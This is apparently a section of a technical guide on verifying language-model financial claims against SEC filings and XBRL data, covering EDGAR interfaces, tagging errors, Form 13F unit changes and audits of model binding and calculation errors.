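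Some XBRL tags may disappear from company filings. In May the SEC proposed to simplify how it classifies companies by size, and asked whether those with assets of $35 million or less should be exempt from XBRL in some or all of their reports (XBRL US, 2026). Existing tagging requirements stay in force for now. In a July comment letter, XBRL US (2026) objected that the wider proposal would change the disclosure requirements of more than 1,000 companies, and that some of them would stop reporting tagged data comparing executives' pay with company performance. XBRL US promotes the standard, so its opposition is expected. Under these changes, a checker that can only read tags would lose part of its record, starting with the smallest companies if the SEC granted the exemption.

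### Fetching a figure from the SEC

The SEC (2021) opened free data interfaces to its filing system, EDGAR, in August 2021. A program requests a web address and gets structured data back, with no registration. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes three that return XBRL facts:

- Company Concept gives every value that one company has reported for one concept, such as accounts payable.
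- Company Facts gives all of a company's concepts at once.
- Frames gives one concept for one period across all companies.

The first two need the company's ten-digit identifier. UA Libraries' *SEC EDGAR API in R* uses Amazon's, 0001018724, in its worked example. New facts normally appear within a minute of a filing, or later at busy times. To check the claim about Apple's operating expenses, a program would request Apple's facts, select the concept OperatingExpenses in US dollars, and keep the value for the period from 29 September 2024 to 27 September 2025. It would get 62,151,000,000, which is the full dollar amount and needs no scaling.

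All three interfaces leave out extension tags and every fact that has a dimension, such as Old Navy's net sales. If a company has several classes of shares and tags the number outstanding separately for each class, Company Facts has no figure for shares outstanding. When a fact is missing, the checker should open the XBRL data in the filing, which contains everything the company tagged, before concluding that the company didn't report the number. For work on many companies, the checker can use the SEC's Financial Statement and Notes Data Sets, which also keep dimensions and extension tags.

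The same fact usually appears in several filings, because companies repeat old figures for comparison. Apple's revenue for fiscal 2024, $391,035 million, is in the 10-K for that year and again in the 10-K for fiscal 2025. A year-end balance, such as cash, normally appears in that year's 10-K, the next three 10-Qs and the following 10-K. Company Facts lists each appearance with the filing's number and date. If the values agree, any of these filings will support the claim. If they differ, the company has changed the figure, and the checker has to decide which version applies.

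A common mistake in handling these repeats is to filter on the fiscal-year field in Company Facts, which gives the fiscal year of the filing, not of the fact. When Apple's report for fiscal 2025 repeats the revenue for 2024, that record is marked 2025. A program that filters on this field will find several revenue figures for "2025" and may return the wrong one. Filtering on the fact's own start and end dates avoids this.

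Frames simplifies further by returning one fact for each company, the last one filed that best fits the calendar period. A "year" may last from 335 to 395 days and a "quarter" from 61 to 121, and the start and end dates may differ between companies. A frame for 2025 would put Apple's year ending in September 2025 beside other companies' years ending in December. Because Frames returns only the last fact filed, a checker can't use it to find which figure investors had on an earlier date. It suits claims that compare many companies, such as "the highest revenue in the industry", as long as the checker then looks at each company's dates.

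### What to store as proof

The SEC's interfaces change with every new filing, and a company can edit its own website without notice. A verdict needs enough detail for someone else to find the same number later. For Apple's operating expenses, the record could hold:

| Item | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accession number | the SEC's unique number for the fiscal 2025 10-K | identifies the exact filing; an amendment has its own number |
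| Tag | OperatingExpenses, with dates, unit and taxonomy edition | shows which measure the checker chose |
| Text position | the tag's identifier in the file, or the table, row and column | lets a reader see the number in its context |
| Frozen copy and hash | the saved 10-K and a fingerprint of it | shows whether the copy has changed |
| Time of retrieval | date and hour | shows which filings existed at the time |

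A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, so a reviewer can recalculate it to confirm that the saved copy is the one the checker used. The hash can't show that the copy was genuine, so the reviewer also uses the accession number to download the filing again and compares the two.

Earnings releases and slides have no tag to store, so the record has to rely more on the figure's position in the text. It should include the row label, the column heading and any note such as "in thousands", since the digits mean little without them.

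Failed searches also need a record. Zhang and colleagues label every item their system looks for as found, missing, impossible to parse or not applicable. The next person then knows to open the document and read the table if an item was impossible to parse, and that there is nothing to find if it was not applicable.

### Reading text, web pages and XBRL

Many checkers give a filing to a language model and ask it for the number. Four accounting and finance researchers found that the error rate depends on the filing's format. They asked a model for 26 accounting measures from a random sample of 5,000 American annual reports from 2014 to 2023, supplying the data as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. Markelevich (2025), one of the four, published a summary, and *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) reported the overall error rates.

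| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Measures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Measures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scaling errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

XBRL almost eliminated scaling errors because it stores full amounts, so the model doesn't have to find a note elsewhere that says "in millions".

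The rest of the table favours XBRL less than the headline figures do. If the scaling errors are a share of all answers, as they appear to be, the other errors come to about 10.1% for plain text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. Apart from scaling errors, then, the format made little difference overall. It made a large difference for measures from the notes, but these barely affect the overall rates, which are close to those for the main statements.

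Invented numbers were rare, at under 2% when the model had the filing. More often, the model copied a real number from the wrong line. Mistakes were more common for larger and more complex companies, which most investors ask about.

Markelevich identifies the model only as "an untrained LLM". According to Lugo, the team later repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which suggests the original model was an older Gemini. Since the first results came out in July 2025, the original model dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The newer version made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. The error rates may not apply to late-2026 models, but the rerun is a reason to test a new model before trusting it with the same job.

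A checker can avoid many of these errors by reading XBRL with a short program instead of a model. Given the concept, the dates and the unit, the program can fetch the exact value, though choosing the concept is still the difficult part.

### When the tags are wrong

XBRL data can be wrong even when the printed report is right, partly because tagging is a large job. In *FINTAGGING*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) extracted 261,457 tagged numbers from 142 annual reports, about 1,840 per report, and the taxonomy they used had 17,688 concepts to choose from. Language models are not yet an obvious remedy, because the 2024 and 2025 models in that study were good at finding the numbers in a report but much worse at choosing the concept for each one. Their accuracy fell almost to zero when they had to choose from the full taxonomy without a shortlist.

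Companies also check their tags less formally than their accounts. The chief executive and finance chief certify the report, but BCLP notes that they don't have to consider the controls over XBRL data when they do so. American auditors don't have to examine the tags either. The printed statement should therefore take precedence when a tag conflicts with it. In Inline XBRL the tag surrounds the printed digits, so the digits rarely differ. Conflicts arise in the scale, sign, dates, dimension or concept that the tag adds.

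The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US publishes automatic rules that catch some of these errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FINAUDITING*, collected 4,545 error messages that the rules had produced for 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. Six of the nine most frequent types show the range:

| Rule | What it flags | Messages | Risk for a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0081 | a total and its part in reversed order | 570 | mistaking a part for the total |
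| 0099 | a statement line with no calculation attached | 386 | no way to test the sum |
| 0015 | a negative value where the concept should be positive | 368 | wrong sign |
| 0001 | a dimension with an unsuitable member | 313 | wrong scope |
| 0126 | a total that differs from the sum of its parts | 260 | wrong total or wrong part |
| 0117 | a breakdown that disagrees with the statement | 202 | wrong figure for a segment or for the whole |

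Sign errors are easy to make. Suppose a company prints the tax it paid as (120) in its cash flow statement, with brackets to show that money went out. The concept for taxes paid already means money going out, so the tagged value should be 120. If the company copies the brackets and tags −120, the data will show that it received a tax refund. A checker that uses this value will reject a correct claim that the company paid $120 million.

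These counts don't show how often tags are wrong, because they cover only companies whose filings triggered a rule. Many of the messages concern the structure of the data and don't affect the reported value. The rules also miss some errors that matter. If a company tags its long-term debt with the concept for total debt, the number can be positive, fit into every sum and pass all the rules.

*FINAUDITING* turned these messages into a test of whether language models can find tagging errors. It has 1,102 cases from 218 filings, each with about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of XBRL data on average. Thirteen models took three tests:

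| Task | Cases | Best result | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the wrong concepts in a statement | 330 | DeepSeek-V3: at least one found in 12.4% of cases | 9.1% |
| Given two related items, name the type of error | 440 | GPT-4o: 91.8% correct | 91.8% |
| Extract a reported value and calculate what it should be | 332 | Fin-o1-14B: 13.9% correct | below 13.9% |

GPT-4o could usually classify an error when shown where to look, but it rarely found one on its own. In the third test, most models made most of their mistakes in the calculation rather than in finding the reported value.

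The scores probably understate what some of the models could do. Each answer had a limit of 512 tokens, which leaves little room for a model that reasons at length before answering. Qwen3-32B and Fin-o1-14B scored zero on the first two tests. Fin-o1-14B came first on the third, although 71% of its failures there were answers in the wrong format. All thirteen models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

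A checker doesn't need a language model for this job. The correct answers in *FINAUDITING* come from the committee's rules, which are ordinary programs, and running the same rules on a filing before using its facts takes little effort. If a rule flags a fact that a claim depends on, the checker can use the printed statement instead. If that is also unclear, it should abstain.

### Records outside the United States

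The order of authority and the tools for reading the record vary by country. Japan's system is the closest to the American one. Companies file annual securities reports with EDINET, a database run by the Financial Services Agency, and tag them in XBRL. These reports often contain separate statements for the whole group and for the parent company alone, so a program has to select the right set as well as the right concept. In April 2024, Japanese law stopped requiring statutory reports for the first and third quarters. For those quarters, the earnings summary, which otherwise ranks third in authority, is now the main official record. Companies publish it through the stock exchange.

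In the European Union, companies listed on regulated markets publish their annual reports as web pages in the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF). Companies that use the international accounting standards tag their consolidated statements with Inline XBRL. Each number in the main statements has its own tag. In the notes, tags generally cover whole passages, so a checker usually has to find a figure in the text that would have its own tag in an American filing. ESEF handles extension tags better, because a company that invents a tag must normally link it to the closest broader concept in the standard taxonomy, so a checker can see roughly where the figure belongs. Auditors also report on whether the tagging follows the rules. But half-yearly reports need no tags. National archives store the documents, so there is no single equivalent of the SEC's Company Facts.

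Hong Kong's official record consists of announcements and reports that listed companies publish on the stock exchange's website, HKEXnews, mostly as PDF files in English and Chinese. Companies release their annual results first in an announcement and later in the full annual report. They must agree the announced figures with their auditors beforehand, which gives the announcement more authority than an American earnings release. Corrections often appear as separate announcements, and the original PDF is left unchanged, so a checker that has found the right document must also search the company's later announcements for a correction.

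Zhang and colleagues measured how much these differences matter. They built a system that extracts 18 standard items, such as revenue and total assets, from annual reports, using XBRL data for the United States and Japan and PDF reports for China. Fixed rules extract each value, and then a language model, GPT-4o in the main test, decides whether to keep it, repair it or send it to a person. The model may repair a value only if the rules failed to find or read it and the filing clearly contains the replacement.

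| | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | XBRL | XBRL | PDF |
| Items filled in | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.3% |
| Items sent to a person | 15.6% | 15.6% | 40.6% |
| Accuracy on reviewed items | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.1% |

More than a third of the Chinese items stayed empty, and the system sent two in five to a person. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to varying PDF layouts, tables that break across pages, and inconsistent names for the same line item. They say Japan's scores were lower because companies there vary more in how they tag and report.

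The comparison is small. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 companies per country but used 20 of them to develop the rules. The percentages for filled and reviewed items match whole counts out of 180, or ten companies with 18 items each. The study left out banks, insurers and securities firms. The countries also differ in their accounting rules and in how well the system's rules fit them, so the gap may not be due entirely to the file format.

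Changing the language model made almost no difference to how many items were filled in or how accurately. Zhang and colleagues tried six models on the American filings, from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All six filled in 95.6% of the items with an accuracy of about 90%, although the cost ranged from $1.47 to $36.96. The models differed mainly in how many items they left for people to review. GPT-5.2 sent 8.9% for review, and a DeepSeek model sent every one. The rules had already settled most values before the model saw them, so better access to the record would probably help more than a stronger model.

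For Chinese reports, letting the model verify and repair values under strict rules gave 82.1% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a simpler model-based system. It also raised the share of items needing review from 26.7% to 40.6%. That increase is acceptable for a checker, because it can abstain on items it can't read, whereas passing a wrong item does harm.

Comparing companies across countries also requires matching each company's line items to a common list, and some items have no match. Companies that use Japanese accounting rules report "ordinary income", which includes interest and other financial items but leaves out tax and extraordinary gains and losses. American statements have no such line. A system might match it to operating income or to income before tax, and either choice would give a plausible number for the wrong measure. A claim about a Japanese company's ordinary income needs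 checking against that line, under its original name, in the company's own report.

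## Matching each number to its company, measure, period, unit and scope

Finding a claimed number somewhere in the right filing does little to show that the claim is correct. An annual report contains more than a thousand numbers, and the important ones appear beside similar ones, such as last year's figure, a subtotal or the figure for one division. A model that gives the wrong number has usually taken it from one of these, so a search for it will succeed. A search can also fail on a correct claim. Apple's 10-K, for example, lists operating expenses as 62,151, in millions, so a search for "$62.2 billion" would miss the figure.

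Matching a claim correctly means identifying the company, measure, period, unit and scope it refers to before comparing any values. Current models still get each of these wrong. The four errors below come from the *NumTrace* audit by Zhu and colleagues, and a financial analyst confirmed them against the filings.

| Part | Question | Model's figure | What the figure was | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
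| Company and scope | Take-Two shares held by the Point72 group | 256 | one member firm's holding | 2,854,645 |
| Measure | Exxon Mobil's debt due within a year | $4,892 million | only the long-term debt due within a year | $4,955 million |
| Period | Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, at the end of fiscal 2026 | $7,832 million | the balance in a first-quarter report | $9,227 million |
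| Unit | an amount in JPMorgan's deferred-pay table | $0.54 million | $542, in a column printed in dollars | $542 |

### Company and scope

A company name is often too vague to match a figure by, because several legal entities can share it. Three investment managers in the Point72 group filed reports that count towards its Take-Two holding, each under its own SEC identifier. GPT-6 Astra copied its answer of 256 shares from one of these reports. The answer has the wrong company, because the figure belongs to a different filer, and the wrong scope, because it covers a small part of the group.

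A figure from the right company can still have the wrong scope. In financial statements, the usual mistake is to give a segment's figure as the whole company's, and XBRL dimensions help catch it. The deferred-pay tables in proxy statements have no such tags. They list each pay plan separately, so an executive who belongs to two plans has two balances, and checking a claim about the total owed to that executive requires adding them.

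### Measure

Exxon Mobil reports two similar figures for debt due within a year in 2024. The total, tagged DebtCurrent in XBRL, includes $63 million of bank loans that the long-term debt figure, tagged LongTermDebtCurrent, leaves out. The values differ by little more than 1%, so neither the name nor the size of the number shows that one has been mistaken for the other.

GPT-6 Astra answered this question by writing that Exxon Mobil had total debt of $41.71 billion, including $4.89 billion of "long-term debt due within one year". That sentence is true on its own, but *NumTrace* counts it as a failure because the question asked for all the debt due within a year. A checker that has only the text should pass the claim, while one that also has the question should report that the figure is accurate but doesn't answer the question.

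### Period

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave $7,832 million as Microsoft's debt balance at the end of its fiscal year in June, but that was the balance at the end of the first quarter, nine months earlier in September.

Companies with unusual fiscal years don't all name them the same way. Gap calls the year that ended on 28 January 2023 fiscal 2022. Nvidia's year ended one day later, and Nvidia calls it fiscal 2023. "Nvidia's revenue in 2022" could therefore mean its fiscal 2022, which ended in January 2022, or its fiscal 2023, which covers most of calendar 2022. The checker should normally follow the company's own naming, but convert the name to dates before searching and match on those dates.

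Mismatched fiscal periods can look like a weakness in the model. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with 500 questions, each about a single reported figure. Claude was 5.6 percentage points more accurate on companies traded in the United States than on those traded elsewhere, a gap Kim and Huang traced to mismatched fiscal periods. Among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, accuracy was higher for those traded elsewhere. The models date from late 2025. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the data vendor whose database the agents searched.

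A quarter is also easy to confuse with the year to date. The income statement in a third-quarter 10-Q usually has one set of columns for three months and another for nine, while the cash flow statement normally covers only the nine months. For example, Gap's $577 million of spending on property and equipment covers the first three quarters of fiscal 2022. A model that finds this figure in the third-quarter report and writes "Gap spent $577 million in the third quarter" has the right company, measure, unit and end date, but the wrong start date. A program that searches XBRL facts by end date alone will make the same mistake, because the three-month and nine-month periods end on the same day.

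A human reader can tell which period a figure covers from its column heading. When Kim and Huang generated their questions, they gave the model a picture of the source page with the relevant cell highlighted, so that the heading, such as "three months ended" or "year ended", was visible. Some periods have no column. American companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so a checker usually has to derive that quarter's figures from the annual ones.

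### Unit

Claude Opus 5.5 made the JPMorgan error by reading a column in dollars as thousands. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because the main statements are usually in thousands or millions and a table a few pages later may not be. A single table can also use two units, as in one headed "in millions, except per share amounts".

The unit also includes the currency and the type of quantity. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of questions about SEC filings, includes wrong currencies and confusion between ratios and amounts in its unit errors. A company may also report the same measure in two currencies. The SEC interfaces keep a separate list of values for each unit, such as net profit in US dollars and in Canadian dollars, so a program that merges the lists could compare a claim in one currency with a fact in the other.

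### How NumTrace tests binding

The October 2026 audit used 540 questions about a frozen collection of 2,163 SEC documents: 120 on the financial statements of 30 large American companies, 200 on deferred pay at the same companies, and 220 on the Form 13F reports of 30 investment managers. Code applies written rules to the filings to produce the reference answers. A programmer who had only the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers, which suggests that the code follows the rules but doesn't show that the rules are right.

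Zhu and colleagues tested three models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in the same four steps:

1. The model writes up to six search queries, and a keyword search returns five passages for each.
2. The model quotes the lines it needs.
3. It chooses a scale for each number and a formula for each answer, and a program does the arithmetic.
4. It writes a short report with a citation after each number.

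The models had no web access and never saw the reference answers. A scoring program gave each number in the report separate verdicts on value, binding and support. A copied number passes on value if its digits match those in the cited place when rounded as in the report. A calculated number passes on value if its inputs match their sources and the arithmetic is right. A number passes on binding only if its company, measure, period, unit and scope all match, and it fails on support if a later version has replaced the cited document.

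| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored claims | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Pass on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Pass on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Pass on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Binding errors | 90 | 71 | 233 |
| Claims that fail any check | 110 | 92 | 345 |
| Binding errors as a share of failing claims | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

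These are the results after corrections to the scoring program. Zhu and colleagues call a binding error "right number, wrong account" and calculate its rate over all N scored claims:

rate = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

For each claim i, Vᵢ is 1 if the value passes and 0 if it fails, and Bᵢ scores the binding in the same way. The product Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ) is 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong. The rate of these errors is 6.2% for Claude (90 ÷ 1,454), 5.3% for GPT and 14.9% for DeepSeek.

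Subtracting one pass rate from the other doesn't give the same answer. For Claude, 99.0 − 93.8 gives 5.2, which is too low because about 1% of its claims had the right binding but the wrong value, and these partly cancel out the binding errors. If 10 claims in 100 fail only on value and another 10 fail only on binding, both pass rates are 90% and the difference is zero, but the binding error rate is 10%. A team that wants this rate has to keep both verdicts for every claim.

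Comparing each answer with a reference value would have caught most of the binding errors, but it would not have shown what was wrong. It would have missed 37 of them because the number happened to be correct. For example, when asked about a limit in Apple's deferred-pay plan for fiscal 2022, one model took the figure of 50% from the proxy statement for fiscal 2024. The limit was the same in both years, so the error did no harm, but the same error would give a wrong number if the limit changed.

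### Where the errors are

The overall rates depend heavily on the questions Zhu and colleagues chose. The table gives the share of scored claims that passed the binding check for each kind of question.

| Subject | Questions | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 120 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Deferred pay | 200 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| 13F: one manager's position | 60 | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
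| 13F: three largest positions | 60 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 64.2% |
| 13F: values before and after the unit change | 40 | 92.7% | 97.8% | 79.3% |
| 13F: group total | 60 | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Questions about Form 13F make up 41% of the total but account for 313 of the 394 binding errors (79%). Without them, the binding error rate would be 1.3% for Claude, 0.4% for GPT and 5.9% for DeepSeek. Someone checking statements about revenue or debt at large American companies should therefore expect much lower binding error rates from Claude and GPT than their overall rates.

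The pass rates also leave out the figures the models declined to give, about 17% to 18% each for Claude and GPT and 3.3% for DeepSeek. The scoring program couldn't score 36.8% of Claude's claims, compared with 4.3% of GPT's, mostly because it had no reference data for the place the claim cited. Each model also got only one try at each question. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues don't rank the models, and small differences between the models mean little.

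### What counts as a binding error

The share of binding errors is high partly because of how the checks are defined. The value check ignores scale, so a number that is wrong by a factor of a thousand still passes. JPMorgan's $542 reported as $0.54 million therefore counts as a binding error, although many people would call it a wrong value. The value check also ignores whether a number is positive or negative. Among 350 statements about a rise or fall that passed on value, 20 had the direction wrong, and all 20 failed on binding.

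Calculated figures raise the share of binding errors further. If a model copies its inputs and does the arithmetic correctly but gets a different result from the reference, the scoring program records an error of measure, on the assumption that the model chose the wrong inputs or formula. There were 179 of these cases, nearly half of all binding errors. Leaving them out reduces binding errors from 82% to 72% of Claude's failing claims, from 77% to 62% of GPT's and from 68% to 54% of DeepSeek's. Binding errors are still the majority for every model, but only narrowly for DeepSeek.

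A wrong formula can reasonably count as a binding error, because a model that correctly subtracts the wrong two numbers gets a real quantity but gives it the wrong name. But the writer has to fix this differently from a copied number with the wrong label, so a checker should report the two errors separately.

The reference answers also involve choices. Of the 216 rules behind them, 22 follow an outside authority such as the SEC's instructions, and Zhu and colleagues made the other 194. In nine of the twelve questions about long-term debt, for instance, the reference answer includes the part due within a year, which the XBRL definition doesn't specify. A model that left that part out would be marked wrong, though an analyst might well agree with its answer.

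### The change of unit on Form 13F

Investment managers with at least $100 million in certain American securities, mainly listed shares, must report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. Each row gives a security, its market value and the number of shares. Managers used to report the value in thousands of dollars, but since 3 January 2023 they have had to report it in whole dollars.

The unit depends on the filing date, not the quarter the report covers. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), any report filed on or after 3 January 2023 uses the new form, including a report for December 2022 or a late amendment for March 2022. A position worth $50 million in both September and December 2022 could therefore appear as 50,000 (in thousands of dollars) in one report and 50,000,000 (in dollars) in the next, and a program that ignored the change would report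 a thousandfold increase.

The row itself doesn't show the change, because the SEC's *EDGAR Release 22.4.1*, which put it into the filing system, redefined the field but kept its name, "value". Some descriptions also still give the old unit. A guide to the SEC's *Form 13F Data Sets* labels the field "x$1000", and the SEC's answers on Form 13F still describe the total as "in thousands" in a passage about amendments. *NumTrace* gave the models each row without a unit, so they had to work it out from the filing date.

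Dividing a holding's value by its number of shares is a quick way to check whether the value is in dollars or thousands of dollars. The financial group Jefferies reported 781,593 Alphabet Class C shares at the end of 2025 with a value of 245,263,869. If the value is in dollars, each share was worth $313.80, but if it is in thousands, each was worth $313,800, which is far too high.

The test matters because managers can report values in the wrong unit. Zhu and colleagues found 13 quarterly reports in which the implied share prices were inconsistent with the official unit, but still used that unit in their reference answers. A checker that finds such a conflict should give no verdict on the dollar value and report the reason. It can still check the number of shares, which doesn't depend on the unit.

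### Group totals on Form 13F

Adding up a group's holding is harder because no single report has to include all of it. When several managers share control over the same securities, only one needs to list them, according to the SEC's *Electronic Submission of Applications for Orders Under the Advisers Act* (2022). The others file a notice naming the manager that reports for them. A manager can also file a combination report, which lists some of its holdings and leaves the rest to another manager's report.

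The cover page of a notice or combination report lists the other managers that report for the filer, so the checker knows which other reports to open. The summary page of a holdings report lists and numbers the other managers whose securities it includes. Column 7 of the table repeats those numbers to show which managers share control of each holding. Neither list includes managers below the $100 million threshold, because the reporting manager adds their shares to its own.

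For a group total, Zhu and colleagues add the named manager's own rows to the rows in other members' reports that Column 7 ties to the group. Including every row in a member's report could add shares that the filings don't tie to the group. Counting only the named manager's rows can leave out most of the holding, as with Point72, though the error is sometimes smaller. Claude gave Prudential's holding of Broadcom as 23,240,649 shares, which was the holding of one manager in the group, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203 shares, so Claude's figure was plausible but 19% too low.

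Adding up a manager's holdings in a company takes care, even within one report. The company can have several rows because the manager holds different classes of its stock or controls some of the shares jointly with others. Option rows carry the name and security number of the underlying shares, so a program that adds every row with the same number will count options as shares. A missing row doesn't prove that the manager held nothing, because managers may leave out positions that are both under 10,000 shares and worth less than $200,000, and the form never includes short positions.

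Between 41.9% and 48.5% of the models' claims about group totals passed the binding check. In half of the 172 binding errors on these questions, the models gave one filer's position as the group's. For 24 of the 60 questions, the named manager's own holding was the right answer because no other member's rows counted that quarter. A program that always gave that holding would have got 40% of the questions right. The models' rates are little better, although they are percentages of claims, not questions.

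The exact percentages are uncertain because all 60 questions come from nine groups. When Zhu and colleagues resampled the groups to account for this, the plausible range for GPT was 22% to 64%, and the ranges for Claude and DeepSeek were also wide. The analyst's review suggests that the true rates may be lower. Among the sampled group claims, the scoring program had passed 14 for binding and failed 59. The analyst judged 11 of the 14 wrong and only one of the 59 correct.

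### Errors that began in the search

In a trial with standard queries, the search step found all the evidence for only 10% of the questions about a manager's three largest positions. Keyword search works poorly for these questions because they don't name the companies to search for.

Asked for Jefferies' three largest positions and how their values had changed, DeepSeek left out the largest, a $796.5 million holding in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It gave the change in the value of the Alphabet holding, $243.54 million, when it should have given the change for the fund, $70.7 million. The inputs and the subtraction were correct, so the claim counts as a binding error.

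Zhu and colleagues accept that missing evidence explains part of the 13F results. An agent that could download a whole table and sort it by value might do much better, but they didn't test one. The models also read the filings as plain text without XBRL tags, so the audit can't show whether tags would have helped with the financial statements. The audit suggests that a checker should load complete 13F tables instead of searching for passages.

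### A matching procedure

The steps below work for a copied figure. For a calculated one, the checker applies them to each input.

1. Write down the company, measure, period, unit and scope from the claim and its context, before looking at any values. Mark whatever the context supplied.
2. Replace the company's name with its SEC identifier. For a group of managers, list every filer that counts.
3. Choose the measure from its definition and row label, and note its close neighbours. For Exxon Mobil's debt, these would include the long-term part due within a year.
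4. Turn the period into dates, using the company's own fiscal calendar. A balance needs one date, while revenue or spending needs a start and an end.
5. Find the unit in the tag, the table heading or, for Form 13F, the filing date. Convert the claim and the record to the same unit, but never convert one of them just because it makes the numbers agree.
6. Set the scope. For a whole company, use facts without dimensions. For anything narrower, name the segment, plan or filer.
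7. Retrieve the fact that fits all five parts. If there is none, or if several fit and have different values, abstain and name the part that is unclear.
8. Compare the values.

Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* already works in this order. It splits a claim into its value and the same five parts, looks up the reference figure in the filing, and then compares the two. If it can't determine the period or the units are incompatible, it skips the claim and gives the reason. So far it covers one annual report each from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, so it is more useful as an example of how to build a checker than as evidence of how well one works.

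Take the claim "Exxon Mobil had $4.89 billion of debt due within a year at the end of 2024":

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Company | Exxon Mobil Corporation |
| Measure | all debt due within a year (DebtCurrent) |
| Period | 31 December 2024, a single date |
| Unit | US dollars; the table is in millions |
| Scope | whole company |
| Fact retrieved | 4,955, or $4.96 billion |
| Verdict | contradicted |

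Searching for the digits becomes useful once the checker has found that the claim is wrong. A search for 4,892 leads to the row for long-term debt due within a year. In the verdict, the checker can then suggest either changing the number to $4.96 billion or keeping $4.89 billion and calling it long-term debt due within a year.

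## Recomputing derived figures and setting the tolerance

A search can't check a derived figure that the company never printed. Apple's income statement for fiscal 2025 doesn't list an operating margin, but dividing its operating income of $133,050 million by its net sales of $416,161 million gives 32.0%. Such figures are common. Of the 420 values in the reference answers that Zhu and colleagues prepared for their questions on financial statements, 104 come from a formula.

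To recompute a derived figure, the checker finds each input with the matching procedure above and applies the right formula. It also needs a tolerance, the largest difference it will allow between its result and the claimed figure. The wrong formula or tolerance can cause a wrong verdict even when every input is right.

### Errors of arithmetic and errors of formula

In 2025, models were clearly worse at calculating figures than at copying them. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took sentences from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, hid one number at a time and asked sixteen models to restore it from the report's tables. Financial experts classified 300 of the numbers by the kind of work needed to restore them. The table gives the share that four of the models each restored correctly.

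| | Copy one cell (212 numbers) | One measure, compared across periods or categories (58) | Two measures (22) | Three or more measures, or several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

The last column covers only eight numbers, so 37.5% means three right answers. A larger set of 2,406 numbers had just ten of the hardest kind, of which Claude restored eight and GPT-4.1 three. Accuracy didn't fall steadily in that set either, as Gemini did better on calculations with two measures (96.3%) than on copying (91.8%). The larger set may also be too easy, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the numbers that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified as answerable.

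One of the harder numbers was the price a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture, which had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of $62.1 million. This was wrong because the venture had a mortgage, and the fund paid only for its share of what remained after the debt. Gemini found a table showing that an 18.1% share of the mortgage was $7.2 million. It worked out that the whole mortgage was about $39.7 million, subtracted this from the purchase price and took 90% of the rest to get the correct answer, $20.2 million.

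More recent research also suggests that wrong inputs and formulas cause far more errors than wrong arithmetic. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. The model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 to a wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but the gap is too wide for a few mislabelled cases to matter. In one case, an agent correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 for a change in Citibank's pension expense, then reported a $6 million increase.

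Errors labelled "calculation errors" can also have causes other than arithmetic. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, analysed a competition in which entrants had to find a reported value in an XBRL filing and work out what it should have been. The two joint winners were right on 97.79% of 680 cases, and the organisers classed 12 and 13 of their remaining errors as calculation errors. At least 11 of the 12 and 12 of the 13 came from a group of cases where, judging by the published examples, the correct answer was the reported number with its sign reversed. These cases required no addition, so the entrant had probably chosen the wrong fact or method. Entrants could use ordinary programs, as Beskorovainyi did, so the scores provide little evidence about language models' arithmetic.

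A checker that only repeats the model's calculation would have passed the $55.9 million, because 62.1 × 0.9 rounds to 55.9. A checker has to establish the inputs and the formula without relying on the model's answer.

### How VeriFin checks a calculation

*VeriFin*, published in August 2026, uses a language model to interpret the question and ordinary programs for most of the rest. It works in five steps:

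1. **Plan.** The language model reads the question and the relevant parts of the filing. It proposes the measure, the inputs, the period, the unit and a formula.
2. **Find the inputs.** A program looks for each input among the filing's XBRL facts. It accepts only a fact with the right period and unit, and uses the filed value even if the language model read a different number from the text.
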